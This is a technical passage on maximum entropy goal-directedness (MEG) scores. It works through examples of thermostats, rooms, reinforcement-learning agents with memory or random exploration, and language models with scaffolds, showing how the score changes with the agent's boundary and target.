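As the heater gets less reliable, the combined score falls gradually to zero, while the thermostat's own score stays at its maximum until the point where its signal has no influence, then drops to zero. If reliability falls further, both scores rise again, because MEG treats consistent failure like consistent success. For example, if the heater follows the signal only 10% of the time, a correct signal is more likely than an incorrect one to make the room uncomfortable.

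The analyst could also keep the signal in the model and add the heater as a second decision. A perfect heater would double the score to 1.386, as any perfect relay does. The 90% heater observes only the signal, so the calculation is the same as for the mouse's unreliable nose. The best-fitting model has each device correct 95% of the time, which gives an average log-probability of −0.397 and a score of 1.386 − 0.397 = 0.989. If the heater could also observe the reading, the score would return to 0.368.

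The score stays at 0.693 when the unreliable heater is outside the boundary, falls to 0.368 when the heater is merged with the thermostat, and rises to 0.989 when the heater is inside as a separate decision. The room is comfortable 90% of the time in all three cases.

### A heater stuck on

When McCarthy's house once got too hot upstairs, he asked whether either of its two thermostats mistakenly believed that something was too cold. He found that neither did, and that a controller had "tried" to turn off the hot water but couldn't because a valve was stuck. He also thought that even after someone has cut a thermostat's wires to the furnace, we should still say it knows whether the room is too cold, because saying so may help with the repair.

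Suppose the thermostat's heater is stuck on in a place where 70% of readings are cold. The room is comfortable in 70% of hours, whatever the thermostat signals. Every signalling policy does equally well, so the thermostat scores zero.

The thermostat scores zero even though it signals exactly as it did before the heater jammed. An observer could still predict every signal by supposing that the thermostat "believed" its heater was working, but MEG doesn't allow for such mistaken beliefs. It fits its model policies to the actual environment, including the jammed heater. McCarthy's explanation, that the controller tried and failed, depends on the controller having a false belief.

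Proposition 3.3 guarantees this zero only if the graph has no path from the signal to the target. However, the score is the same whether or not the analyst deletes the useless arrow from the signal to the heater.

Next, we treat the heater as the decision. If the model lets the heater's setting depend on the reading, the alternatives include heaters that switch off when the reading is warm, and these do better than the stuck heater. That heater's setting is correct 70% of the time, which gives a score of 0.693 − 0.611 = 0.082.

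If the heater's action can't depend on the reading in the model, the only deterministic policies are always on, which succeeds 70% of the time, and always off, which succeeds 30% of the time. The stuck heater is always on, which is the best policy available without the reading, so it scores 0.693.

Both models describe the jammed heater correctly. It responds to nothing, so deleting the arrow from the reading doesn't change any predictions, but it multiplies the score by more than eight. Because the broken heater doesn't use that arrow, an analyst who draws only the arrows the machine uses would leave it out and give the heater the highest possible score.

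The score of 0.693 also does not depend on how much better "always on" does than "always off". If 51% of readings were cold, a heater modelled without access to the reading would still score 0.693, while one modelled with access would score 0.0002. At exactly 50%, the heater would score zero under both models.

An analyst could also list "on" as the jammed heater's only option, much as Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a stone in the mouse's place, unable to move in any direction. The heater then scores zero, like the lectern that can only stay put. Its score is therefore 0, 0.082 or 0.693, depending on whether the model includes "off" as an option and, if so, whether the heater's action can depend on the reading.

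### Counting the room in

When the whole room is the agent, the room's temperature is the decision and the weather is the observation. The analyst sums out any thermostat and heater inside. The weather is cold or warm with equal probability. The room's temperature is also cold or warm, and an overheated room counts as warm.

A thermostat keeps a heated room warm in all weather. An unheated room is warm in warm weather and cold in cold weather, and a cellar is always cold.

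If the room's temperature is the only target, counting the room as part of the agent makes that temperature both the agent's action and its target. A utility function can give different values to warm and cold, but these values can't depend on the weather. Every maximum-entropy policy therefore makes the room warm with the same probability $q$ in all weathers. With $q = 1$, the model predicts the heated room perfectly, and with $q = 0$ it predicts the cellar perfectly, so both score 0.693. The unheated room is warm half the time, so no value of $q$ predicts it better than a coin toss, and it scores zero.

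If the goal may also depend on the weather, all three rooms score 0.693. A utility function can then reward a room for being warm in warm weather and cold in cold weather, and the unheated room follows the only policy that always earns that reward. If the goal may depend only on the weather, all three score zero, because no room can change the weather.

There is a general formula behind these numbers. Write $K$ for the room's temperature and $W$ for the weather. When $K$ is the only target, searching over utility functions amounts to searching over $q$, and the best $q$ is the actual frequency of warm hours. When the weather is also a target, the model can have a separate frequency for each kind of weather. The scores are therefore

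$$\text{MEG}_{\{K\}}(K) = \ln 2 - H(K), \qquad \text{MEG}_{\{K, W\}}(K) = \ln 2 - H(K \mid W),$$

where $H(K)$ is the entropy of the temperature and $H(K \mid W)$ is the entropy that remains once we know the weather. The difference between the scores is the mutual information between temperature and weather, which is the amount that one tells us about the other. It is zero for the heated room and the cellar, and 0.693 for the unheated room.

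With the 90% heater in the heated room, the room is always warm in warm weather, even when the heater comes on by mistake, and warm 90% of the time in cold weather. Overall, it is warm 95% of the time. The score is 0.693 − 0.199 = 0.495 nats when the room's temperature is the only target, and adding the weather as a target raises it to 0.531. The gain of 0.036 nats is the information the room's temperature provides about the weather, since a cold room now always means cold weather.

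MacDermott and colleagues' remark about deterministic policies and their own actions requires a rich enough class of utility functions, and the unheated room shows why this condition matters. The room's policy is deterministic, but it scores zero when its own temperature is the only target. For a single decision, a deterministic policy gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions only if it always does the same thing, or if the utility function can also depend on what the agent observes. The faultless thermostat also scores zero when its own signal is the only target, because it signals on half the time, but it scores 0.693 when the reading is also a target.

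### Constancy and control

With the temperature as the only target, the score measures how constant the temperature is, but not what keeps it constant. The heated room and the cellar get the same score, although only the room has a device that counteracts the weather.

Looking for constancy in a controlled room is reasonable. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, imagined choosing between two water baths by testing each for a day against similar disturbances. He would buy the one whose temperature record gave him no information about what heat or cold had reached it. In the terms used above, the mutual information between the record and the disturbances is zero for the better bath. Both a perfect thermostat and the cellar pass this test.

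Ashby required a regulator to keep the temperature within close limits and required those limits to be the desired ones. The cellar fails the second requirement if its owner wants it warm. An analyst who knows which temperature is desired can fix the utility function in advance and use the signed variant of MEG, which gives the heated room 0.693, the unheated room zero and the cellar −0.693. But a room that has no thermostat and is always warm because it is above a bakery would also score 0.693.

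Ashby also described a regulator as something that, when placed between the disturbances and the thing that matters, reduces the variety that gets through. The thermostat and its heater pass this test, since the room's temperature would follow the weather without them. The earth around the cellar also passes, since the cellar's temperature would follow the weather if it were dug out and exposed to the air. Passing the test shows that something is blocking the weather's influence, which both a control system and a thick layer of soil can do.

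Virgo and colleagues meet the same difficulty with a doorstop. They call an agent a good regulator if the agent and its environment together have at least one set of good states that they never leave once they enter it. A doorstop qualifies because it achieves its goal merely by existing, and a cellar qualifies if "good" means cold. They prove that an observer can interpret every good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently. But they accept that this interpretation may be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so the belief an observer attributes to it never changes.

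On this view, what sets the heated room apart is the thermostat inside it. Its signal varies with the weather, so an observer can read it as a changing belief about the cold. When the analyst sums out the signal, this difference disappears from the model. What remains is a room that is always warm and another that is always cold. (In the same way, Abel and colleagues note that even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° can be understood as having that as its goal.)

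The heated room still contains information about the weather, but the room's temperature doesn't reveal it. The heater runs in exactly the cold hours, so the fuel bill records the weather perfectly. A boundary around only the air in the room leaves this information outside the agent, as *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* requires, but a boundary that also includes the heater and its fuel brings it inside. The MEG score is 0.693 for both boundaries, as long as the analyst scores temperature as the only output.

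Moving the boundary back around the thermostat gives the heated room and the cellar different scores. With the signal as the decision and the room's temperature as the target, the thermostat scores 0.347. If its goal is warmth, we can predict with certainty that it will signal on in cold weather. In warm weather the room is warm whatever the signal, so the most random successful policy chooses on or off with equal probability, which halves the score from 0.693. A switch on the cellar wall that isn't connected to anything scores zero. The wide boundary gives the two rooms equal scores because it measures how predictable the temperature is, while the narrow one measures whether the switch affects it. Under a different climate the rooms might score differently even with the wide boundary, but the scores here use only the weather that actually occurs.

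### Moving the target outward

So far the target has been in or near the room. An analyst might prefer one further away, such as whether the occupants complain, on the grounds that this is what a thermostat is for. Theorem 4.1 of MacDermott and colleagues limits what this can do to the score. Let $\mathbf{D}$ be the decisions, $\mathbf{T}$ a distant target and $\mathbf{M}$ a set of nearer variables. If $\mathbf{M}$ blocks every path in the graph between the decisions and the distant target, then

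$$\text{MEG}_{\mathbf{T}}(\mathbf{D}) \le \text{MEG}_{\mathbf{M}}(\mathbf{D}).$$

The proof converts each goal about the distant target into an equivalent goal about the nearer variables. Given a utility function $U_{\mathbf{T}}$, it gives each value $m$ of the nearer variables the average utility that follows from it:

$$U_{\mathbf{M}}(m) = \sum_t P(t \mid m)\, U_{\mathbf{T}}(t)$$

Because $\mathbf{M}$ blocks every path, the probabilities $P(t \mid m)$ are the same for every policy. Each policy therefore has the same expected utility under both functions, so the two functions have the same maximum-entropy policies. A search over all utility functions on $\mathbf{M}$ thus covers everything a search over those on $\mathbf{T}$ would find, and perhaps more.

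Suppose the occupants complain in 5% of hours when the room is comfortable and in 60% when it isn't. If a complaint has a utility of −1, the expected utility is −0.05 for a comfortable room and −0.60 for an uncomfortable one. This is the original goal of comfort on a different scale, so the faultless thermostat scores 0.693 for avoiding complaints, the same as for comfort, even though the occupants are unreliable.

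Now suppose the occupants complain whenever they are cold but never when they are hot. The thermostat scores 0.693 when the target is the state of the room, which can be too cold, comfortable or too hot. Moving the target outward to the complaints halves the score to 0.347. Complaints don't distinguish a comfortable room from a hot one, so a wish to avoid them doesn't predict what the thermostat will signal after a warm reading.

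MacDermott and colleagues call the nearer variables in such cases pseudo-terminal goals. They write that an agent that is goal-directed towards next week must also be goal-directed towards tomorrow, so an analyst needn't look arbitrarily far ahead for evidence. In the thermostat's case, an analyst who can measure the full state of the room has no reason to also measure the complaints it causes or the calls to the landlord that follow, because doing so can't reveal any goal-directedness that measuring the room wouldn't.

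The theorem requires every path to go through the nearer variables. The heater's state lies between the signal and the room's comfort, but the thermostat scores zero for the heater's state and 0.693 for comfort. The theorem allows this because the reading is also connected to comfort by a path that bypasses the heater. Whether the heater should be on depends on how cold the room was to begin with.

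The same thing can happen when the room is the agent. If the occupants dress for the weather and are comfortable only when the room matches it, the unheated room always suits them. It scores 0.693 with their comfort as the target, but zero with its own temperature as the target. The heated room and the cellar each suit them half the time and score zero. Moving the target outward therefore reverses the ranking of the rooms.

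The theorem doesn't rule this out, even though the room's temperature is the decision itself and no variable could be closer to the decision. The proof fails when the probability of comfort at a given temperature depends on the policy, as it does here. For these occupants, a warm hour is always comfortable in the unheated room, where it occurs only in warm weather, but is comfortable only half the time in the heated room.

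The theorem also holds the decisions fixed and changes only the target, so it doesn't guarantee how the score will change when the boundary moves. When comfort stays the target, counting the heater as part of the thermostat lowers the score from 0.693 to 0.368 if the heater sometimes doesn't follow the thermostat's signal. If the heater is stuck, the score rises from zero to 0.082 or 0.693.

### Scores for every boundary and target

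Readings and weather are cold or warm with equal probability, except in the stuck-heater case, where 70% of readings are cold. The ceiling is 1.386 in the two rows where the signal and the heater are both decisions, and 0.693 in every other row. The table leaves out the case of a heater with only one option, where the ceiling would be zero.

| System | Decision | Observation | Target | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
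| Faultless thermostat, perfect heater | Signal | Reading | Comfort, or the full state of the room | 0.693 |
| Same | Signal | Reading | Heater's state, or the signal itself | 0 |
| Same | Signal | Reading | Signal and reading | 0.693 |
| Same | Signal | Reading | Temperature (cold or warm), or complaints about cold only | 0.347 |
| Same | Signal and heater | Reading for the signal, signal for the heater | Comfort | 1.386 |
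| Faultless thermostat, heater obeys 90% | Signal | Reading | Comfort | 0.693 |
| Same | Heater, signal summed out | Reading | Comfort | 0.368 |
| Same | Signal and heater | Reading for the signal, signal for the heater | Comfort | 0.989 |
| Faultless thermostat, heater stuck on | Signal | Reading | Comfort | 0 |
| Same | Heater | Reading | Comfort | 0.082 |
| Same | Heater | None | Comfort | 0.693 |
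| Heated room | Temperature | Weather | Temperature | 0.693 |
| Unheated room | Temperature | Weather | Temperature | 0 |
| Cellar | Temperature | Weather | Temperature | 0.693 |
| Any of the three rooms | Temperature | Weather | Temperature and weather | 0.693 |
| Any of the three rooms | Temperature | Weather | Weather | 0 |
| Heated room, heater obeys 90% | Temperature | Weather | Temperature | 0.495 |
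| Same | Temperature | Weather | Temperature and weather | 0.531 |
| Heated room or cellar | Temperature | Weather | Comfort of occupants dressed for the weather | 0 |
| Unheated room | Temperature | Weather | Comfort of occupants dressed for the weather | 0.693 |
| Switch in the cellar, connected to nothing | Signal | Weather | Temperature | 0 |

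## What happens to a reinforcement-learning policy's score when its memory and its random choices are moved?

A program with an imperfect memory can score 0.693 nats if the memory counts as part of its environment and 0.368 if it counts as part of the program. A mouse that sometimes makes a random wrong move gets the same two scores, depending on whether the randomness counts as part of the environment or part of the mouse. Engineers build systems with the memory on either side of the boundary, so similar programs can get different scores only because their designers placed the boundary differently.

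### A corridor and a one-bit memory

A reinforcement-learning program walks down a corridor. At the entrance, a cue points left or right with equal probability. The corridor forks at the far end, where the program can no longer see the cue. It has only a one-bit memory of the cue, which is correct 90% of the time. The program turns in the direction stored in its memory and earns a reward if the turn matches the cue.

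In the first case, the memory is part of the environment, so the turn is the only decision, and the program observes the memory before making it. Following the memory earns the reward 90% of the time, doing the opposite earns it 10% of the time, and always turning the same way earns it half the time. The program follows the single best policy, so it scores 0.693.

If the analyst makes the memory part of the agent by summing over it, the turn depends directly on the cue, and the program turns the correct way 90% of the time. Its score is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. As with the mouse's noisy nose, the alternatives now include a program that never forgets.

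Memories differ from noses in that their errors accumulate with time. Suppose the walk takes ten steps, and at each step the bit keeps its value with probability 0.95 and flips otherwise. Two flips cancel out, so the probability that the bit is correct at the fork is

$$\frac{1 + (2 \times 0.95 - 1)^{10}}{2} = \frac{1 + 0.9^{10}}{2} = 0.674.$$

The program still scores 0.693 when its memory is outside the agent, but only 0.062 when the memory is summed in. If MEG is read as evidence, multiplying the odds in favour of the goal by 100 would take about seven trips under the first boundary and about 74 under the second.

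In a corridor of fifty steps, the memory is correct 50.3% of the time. The combined score is about 0.00001, but the turn alone still scores 0.693, because following even a nearly worthless memory is the best policy for a program with no other information.

### Writing things down

Suppose the program now has a notebook. It writes "left" or "right" when it sees the cue, then reads the note at the fork. If the notebook is perfect and the analyst also counts the writing as a decision, the score doubles to 1.386, as it does for any two-link chain of perfect copies. If the program can also see the cue from the fork, the score falls back to 0.693, as it did when the mouse could see the cheese as well as smell it.

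Now suppose the notebook is unreliable. The program always writes the correct direction, but one note in ten changes to the opposite before the program reads it. If the analyst scores the writing and the turn and treats the change as part of the environment, the score is still 1.386, because no other way of writing and reading gets more than 90% of turns right. If the analyst scores the note as it stands at the fork, together with the turn, the errors fall inside the agent's boundary and the score is 0.989.

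The ten-step memory shows how large these differences can get. Think of it as ten notes, each copied from the one before with 95% accuracy, and add every copy as a decision. With the turn, that makes eleven binary decisions and a ceiling of 7.62. On an average trip, 10.5 of the eleven are correct and 0.5 are wrong. The best-fitting model therefore makes each one correct with probability 10.5/11, or 21/22, and the score is

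$$11 \ln 2 + 10.5 \ln \tfrac{21}{22} + 0.5 \ln \tfrac{1}{22} = 5.59.$$

The same walk scores 0.062 when the analyst sums the copies out, about ninety times less. Dividing by the ceiling narrows the gap to normalised scores of 0.73 and 0.09. Each copy is too accurate to be easily explained by chance, even though very little of the message as a whole gets through.

| Memory | Decisions | Ceiling | Score |
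|---|---|---|---|
| 90% reliable | Turn, which observes the memory | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Same | Turn, memory summed out | 0.693 | 0.368 |
| Same | Memory and turn | 1.386 | 0.989 |
| Same | Writing and turn, errors left to the environment | 1.386 | 1.386 |
| Ten steps, 95% reliable at each | Turn, which observes the memory | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Same | Turn, memory summed out | 0.693 | 0.062 |
| Same | Ten copies and turn | 7.62 | 5.59 |
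| Perfect notebook | Writing and turn | 1.386 | 1.386 |
| Same | Writing and turn, which also observes the cue | 1.386 | 0.693 |

### Leaving out the cue

An analyst who watches only the fork might leave the cue out of the model. The remaining arrows run from the memory to the turn and from the turn to the reward. With the 90% memory, the program earns the reward after 90% of its left turns and 90% of its right turns. In a model fitted to these records, the reward is equally likely whichever way the program turns, so every policy does equally well and the score is zero.

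The thermostat with the jammed heater also scored zero, but its signals really had no effect on the room, as an experimenter could have confirmed by forcing it to send different ones. In the corridor, the same kind of experiment would refute the model. If someone forces the program to turn left every time, it earns the reward on half of its trips, whereas the model predicts 90%.

The mistake is leaving out the cue, which affects both the memory and the reward. A causal network must include any common cause of two of its variables. Without the cue, the analyst has to choose between two wrong models. One gives each turn a 90% chance of reward, which fits the records but not the experiment. The other gives each turn a 50% chance, which fits the experiment but doesn't explain why the program does so well.

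Adding an arrow from the memory to the reward would bring the score back to 0.693, because the model could then represent that turns matching the memory usually earn the reward. But if someone scrambled the memory, the model would still wrongly predict that the program keeps earning the reward 90% of the time, when it would succeed only half the time.

MacDermott and colleagues note that their algorithms for Markov decision processes need no explicit causal model, so they avoid the problem of hidden common causes as long as the analyst can run other policies in the environment. In the corridor, a few dozen trips with a policy that always turns left would be enough to show that something is missing.

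### Programs that keep their memory outside

Reinforcement-learning researchers have long treated memory as part of the environment. *The Act of Remembering* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea to Michael Littman, who in 1993 discussed a hypothetical agent that learns to control an external binary memory. It credits the first experiments with such memories to *Learning Policies with External Memory* (Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling, 1999), which acknowledges earlier work by Littman and by Mario Martín.

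In one of Peshkin and colleagues' tasks, a cart drives from an unloading point to a loading point and back. The cart can't see whether it is loaded, and the places in between look the same in both directions. One bit of memory solves the problem. The cart sets the bit at the unloading point and drives right while the bit is set. At the loading point it clears the bit and drives left.

Peshkin and colleagues divide the agent into a set of memory bits and a learner that reads and changes them. They call the learner alone the "internal agent" and the learner together with the bits the "entire agent". The internal agent responds only to what it currently observes, but with enough bits, its best policy makes the entire agent behave optimally. A MEG calculation could use either boundary. It would compare the internal agent's policy with other ways of using the bits, or the entire agent's policy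 with other ways of using everything that has happened so far.

The way the cart writes to its memory also affects the ceiling. Peshkin and colleagues consider two designs. In one, the cart can write while it moves, which multiplies its number of options by $2^L$ for $L$ bits of memory. Each bit then adds 0.693 nats to the ceiling at every step, whether or not the cart has anything to record. In the other, writing is a separate action that uses up a step.

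Toro Icarte and colleagues give a general definition of a memory-augmented environment, in which the policy observes both the world and the memory at each step and chooses an action on each. In one of their tasks, an agent has to reach a cookie against a force that pulls it downwards, and it can switch the force off by pressing a button. The agent can't observe whether the force is on, but one bit of memory is enough to record this. Two standard learning algorithms still failed to use the bit consistently, which Toro Icarte and colleagues attribute partly to the agent's freedom to write anything to memory. If the agent records that the force is off before it has pressed the button, it will seem to the agent that its situation has improved. Memories worked better when they could store only observations the agent had actually made.

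The more common design is a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next inside the network. Suppose two programs walk the corridor and remember the cue 90% of the time, one with a recurrent network and the other with an external bit. They turn the correct way equally often. But if the analyst scores the turn and draws the boundary around each network, the program with the recurrent network scores 0.368 and the one with the external bit scores 0.693.

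### Paths on the floor

In these designs, the engineer supplies a memory and ways to write to it. Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, asked whether an ordinary environment can also serve as memory. They define an artifact as an observation that guarantees the agent made some other observation earlier. For example, if a reader called Alice folds down the corner of a page and later sees the folded page, she knows that she must have seen it unfolded before. They prove that any history containing an artifact has at least one observation that can be dropped without losing any information about what the agent will observe next.

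Their definition of externalised memory compares an environment that has artifacts with a copy in which added noise makes them unreliable. An agent externalises memory if every agent of the same design with the same capacity or less does worse in the copy. Capacity means the number of weights the agent can learn. On this definition, the environment therefore replaces part of the agent's learned habits, and only indirectly a record of particular events.

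Martin and colleagues ran their experiments on a 13 by 13 grid. Each cell displays its own faint pattern of black and white pixels. The agent sees only the pixels around it and must learn to reach a hidden goal, which earns a reward of 1. They ran every condition with 30 random seeds. The simplest agents estimate the value of each move as a weighted sum of the pixels they see, and agents with fewer weights see a smaller patch.

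An agent with 16 weights per action earned an average total reward of 6,467 when the shortest path was visible on the floor. Without the path, an agent of the same size earned 184, and one with 64 weights per action earned 1,921. Other markings helped less, but agents with 256 weights that could see either a path generated by random moves or a few geometric landmarks still outperformed agents with 400 weights and no path.

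The results were weaker when the agent itself left the path, a noisy trail that appeared wherever it had been and gradually faded. With 16 weights, the trail raised the average reward only from 184 to 250. With 256 weights, agents with a trail earned 7,599, significantly more than the 6,434 earned by agents with 400 weights and no trail. For agents with 400 weights, Martin and colleagues report only weaker evidence, at the 0.11 level.

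Even the result at 256 weights is less certain than it looks. The test compares a small agent that has a trail with a larger agent that doesn't, but the definition requires a comparison with agents of the same size or smaller. Beating the larger agent would be enough if larger agents always did better, but without a trail, the agents with 256 weights earned 6,842, more than those with 400. Among agents with 256 weights, those with a trail earned 757 more than those without, with standard errors of 284 and 452 on the two averages. The difference is about 1.4 times its standard error, so it is not significant at the usual 5% level.

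Drawing a path on the floor also counts as a rebuilding under MEG, because it changes how the agent behaves. A difference in MEG between the two floors would combine a change in performance with a change in the information available to the alternative policies. The experiments therefore don't show how the score responds to a redrawn boundary. They do show that one can't always find an agent's memory by looking inside it, so an analyst who sums the memory into the agent may have to include part of the floor.

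A trail also differs from a notebook because the agent leaves it just by walking. Each move marks the floor, so the analyst has no separate act of writing to add as a decision.

### Whose dice?

Reinforcement-learning policies often include deliberate randomness. The textbook chapter *Monte Carlo Methods* explains that a learner that always makes the same choice in a given situation never finds out what reward the other choices would have brought. A common solution is to choose an action uniformly at random with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise take the action that seems best.

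This randomness can go on either side of the boundary. *5.4 Monte Carlo Control without Exploring Starts*, a set of reading notes, describes a way to reason about such policies by imagining a new environment with the randomness "moved inside" it. The agent chooses an action, and the new environment sometimes carries out a random one instead.

Suppose a mouse can see the cheese and heads toward it, except on one trial in five, when it moves at random. Half of its random moves are right, so it goes the wrong way 10% of the time. If the randomness counts as part of the mouse, the decision is the move the mouse actually makes, and the score is 0.368. If the randomness counts as part of the environment, the decision is the move the mouse intends, which is always toward the cheese, and the score is 0.693.

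As with the unreliable heater, the amount of randomness affects the score only when the randomness is inside the boundary. The mouse's score depends only on how often it errs, because it has only one possible mistake, but with several possible mistakes the score also depends on how bad each one is. For example, a walker taking a single step beside a cliff might have four possible moves. Stepping ahead has a utility of 0, each of two ways of dawdling has a utility of −1, and going over the edge has a utility of −20. A walker that moves at random 10% of the time steps ahead with probability 0.925 and makes each of the other moves with probability 0.025, so its expected utility is −0.55.

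The most random policy with the same expected utility steps ahead only 45% of the time. It dawdles nearly all the rest of the time and goes over the edge about twice in 100,000 steps. Its entropy is 1.069 nats, so the walker's score is 1.386 − 1.069 = 0.317. Another walker also steps ahead 92.5% of the time but dawdles the rest of the time, so it never goes over the edge. It scores 1.068.

Someone who knew the first walker's habits would face only 0.349 nats of uncertainty per step. But an agent that wanted to avoid the cliff would make serious mistakes much less often than minor ones, and with random exploration, all mistakes are equally likely. If the randomness is counted as part of the environment, the first walker always chooses to step ahead, and it scores the full 1.386.

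### Back to CliffWorld

In MacDermott and colleagues' CliffWorld experiments, the random wind belongs to the environment and the random exploration belongs to the policy. The cliff runs along the direct route from start to goal, and on 30% of moves the wind pushes the agent one extra square towards the cliff. The reward is +10 in the goal square, −10 in the cliff squares and −1 everywhere else.

MacDermott and colleagues scored each policy first for this reward and then with the utility function unknown. In the second case, they used a small neural network to search for the function of the agent's location that best predicted its behaviour.

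| Policy | Score for the environment's reward | Score with unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, one-square goal | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 10% random exploration | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 20% | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.008 | 0.091 |

The score for the environment's reward falls by 94% between the first two rows, from 37.8 for the optimal agent to 2.4 for the exploring policy. This happens even though the exploring policy acts at random on only a tenth of its moves, while the wind disturbs nearly a third of the optimal agent's.

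The formula from earlier, the ceiling minus the entropy of the most random equally successful policy, explains why so little exploration lowers the score so much. CliffWorld is a Markov decision process, so the score for a known reward depends on the policy only through its expected utility. The exploring policy makes the best move at least 90% of the time, but some of its random moves take it over the cliff, which greatly lowers its expected utility. Another policy could act much more randomly and do just as well if it were careful near the edge. A score of 2.4 means that the most random such policy has an entropy within 2.4 nats of the maximum for the whole episode. If the agent has four moves to choose from, a score of 37.8 requires an episode of at least 28 decisions, so the most random policy is close to uniformly random on most of them.

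The exact size of the fall is less certain, because the first row comes from a different experiment. The 37.8 figure comes from a series in which MacDermott and colleagues varied the size of the goal. The exploration figures come from a series that starts at 10%, with no score for zero exploration. The paper doesn't state how long an episode lasts, so readers can't calculate from it how much exploration reduces expected utility.

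The small rise between 70% and 90% exploration also makes sense, since doing worse than a random policy raises the score too. A policy with 90% exploration may do slightly worse, because it drifts along the cliff without enough control to stay off it. (The numerical search for the best $\beta$ may also have stopped a little early.)

Counting the exploration as part of the environment would not necessarily bring the score of 2.4 back up to 37.8. In a single step beside a cliff, stepping ahead is the best intention with or without random slips, but over a whole journey, slips affect which route is best. An agent that knows the world will sometimes push it in a random direction should keep further from the edge, so a policy that was optimal without slips may no longer be optimal with them.

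In a smaller example, a mouse can cross a ledge, which is worth 10 if it keeps its footing and −20 if it slips, or take a detour worth 8. It always takes the ledge and slips 10% of the time, so it gets 7 on average. If we count the slips as the mouse's own choices, it decides both its route and its footing. A mouse that chose both at random would average 1.5, so this one does well by comparison, and it scores 0.128. If we count the slips as part of the environment, the mouse decides only its route. It then scores 0.693 for consistently choosing the worse route, since the ledge averages 7 and the detour is worth 8. The signed variant of MEG makes that second score negative, so moving the slips changes the score from 0.128 to −0.693.

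The scores with unknown utility fall much more slowly. At 10% exploration, some function of the agent's location predicts its behaviour far better than the environment's reward does, by at least 23.7 nats. MacDermott and colleagues don't describe that function. It might assign a high value to the agent's usual route and only a mild penalty to going over the cliff, about the same as for any other slip. Random exploration would then look much more like the mistakes of an agent pursuing that goal.

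All the figures for unknown utility are lower bounds, because the search can settle on a function that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. The first row of the table shows this. The environment's reward is a function of location, so a complete search would score at least 37.8 for the optimal policy, but MacDermott and colleagues' searches averaged 34.3.

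## What happens to a language model's score when its scaffold and tools are counted as part of it?

Counting the scaffold and tools as part of a language model can raise or lower its score. When a weak model writes five candidate answers and a perfect checker picks one, the score rises from 0.768 nats for all five answers together to 1.480 for the chosen answer. When a good model sends a query to an unreliable search tool, the score falls from 1.758 nats for the query to 1.094 for the answer the tool returns.

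### Three places to draw the line

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The scaffold, or harness, is the program around the model that prompts it, samples from it, checks its outputs and passes them on. Tools are other programs the scaffold can call, such as a search engine or a code interpreter.

If the boundary includes only the model, the decisions are the texts the model writes, and the observations are whatever the scaffold passes to it. If the boundary also includes the scaffold, the observation is the user's question, and the decision is the scaffold's final output, which may be an answer or a tool request. The analyst sums out any intermediate drafts. If the boundary includes the tools too, the decision is the result returned after the tools run.

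The worked examples all assume that the goal is a right answer, that the question determines which answer is right, and that every decision can depend on the question. The alternative policies therefore include some that always act on the right answer. The examples also assume that a model writing several answers to one question writes each without seeing the others.

### Text as its own target

The easiest score to calculate would treat the model's text as both the decision and the target. MacDermott and colleagues warned that we would learn little from such a score, and a short derivation shows why.

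Suppose every reply $Y$ to a prompt $X$ is $n$ tokens long, from a vocabulary of $V$ tokens. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) writes the probability of a reply as a product of next-token probabilities, each spread over the whole vocabulary. A utility function that may depend on both prompt and reply can simply be the logarithm of that product, $U(x, y) = \ln \pi(y \mid x)$. At $\beta = 1$, the maximum-entropy policy chooses each reply with probability proportional to $\exp(U)$, which is $\pi(y \mid x)$. It reproduces the model exactly, and no other policy can predict the model better. The score is

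$$\text{MEG}_{\{X, Y\}}(Y) = n \ln V - H(Y \mid X).$$

This is the same formula as for the room whose temperature and weather were both targets, with text in place of temperature, so the score depends only on how random the text is. A program that answers every prompt with the same word repeated $n$ times gets the maximum score, and so does an expert that always gives the same careful reply to the same prompt. Lowering the model's sampling temperature, which makes its text less random, raises the score regardless of the model's goal.

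MacDermott and colleagues mention that penalising complicated utility functions is another way to avoid this result, besides leaving the actions out of the targets. A utility function that copies a whole language model would then receive a heavy penalty.

### Tokens and answers

Even when the goal is outside the text, the analyst must decide how much text counts as one decision. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019) describes a language model as a policy whose actions are symbols and whose states are the text so far. *Entropy-Regularized Token-Level Policy Optimization* (2024) trains agents on that basis, splitting each action into tokens, giving every token a soft value, and applying the reward at the last token. MEG uses the same kind of soft value, so a token-level score is well defined.

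With a vocabulary of 100,000, each token adds $\ln 100{,}000 = 11.5$ nats to the ceiling. A two-option answer has a ceiling of 0.693.

Writing a token has a certain effect on the text, and each token is chosen with all the earlier ones in view. The calculation therefore reduces to counting. If a fraction $f$ of all possible replies are right, and the system gives a right one with probability $a$, then

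$$\text{MEG} = a \ln \frac{a}{f} + (1 - a) \ln \frac{1 - a}{1 - f}.$$

Suppose a model answers a two-option question with a single token, A or B. Then $f$ is one half at the answer level and one in 100,000 at the token level.

| Model | Answer-level score | Normalised | Token-level score | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin between A and B | 0 | 0 | 5.063 | 0.44 |
| Right 70% of the time | 0.082 | 0.12 | 7.448 | 0.65 |
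| Always right | 0.693 | 1.00 | 11.513 | 1.00 |

The coin-tossing model scores 5.063 nats at the token level because it always answers A or B, when it could have written any of 99,998 other tokens. Answering only A or B also accounts for about two-thirds of the token-level score of the model that is right 70% of the time. Dividing each score by its ceiling doesn't remove this contribution, so scores at the two levels still aren't comparable.

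Now suppose the model writes 199 tokens of reasoning before the same one-token answer. Success depends only on the last token, so $f$ and the score of 7.448 stay the same. The ceiling rises to 2,303, and the normalised score falls to 0.003. The most random policy with the same success rate writes 199 random tokens and then gives the right answer 70% of the time. A real model may need its reasoning to find the answer, but MEG compares it with policies that can answer directly from the question.

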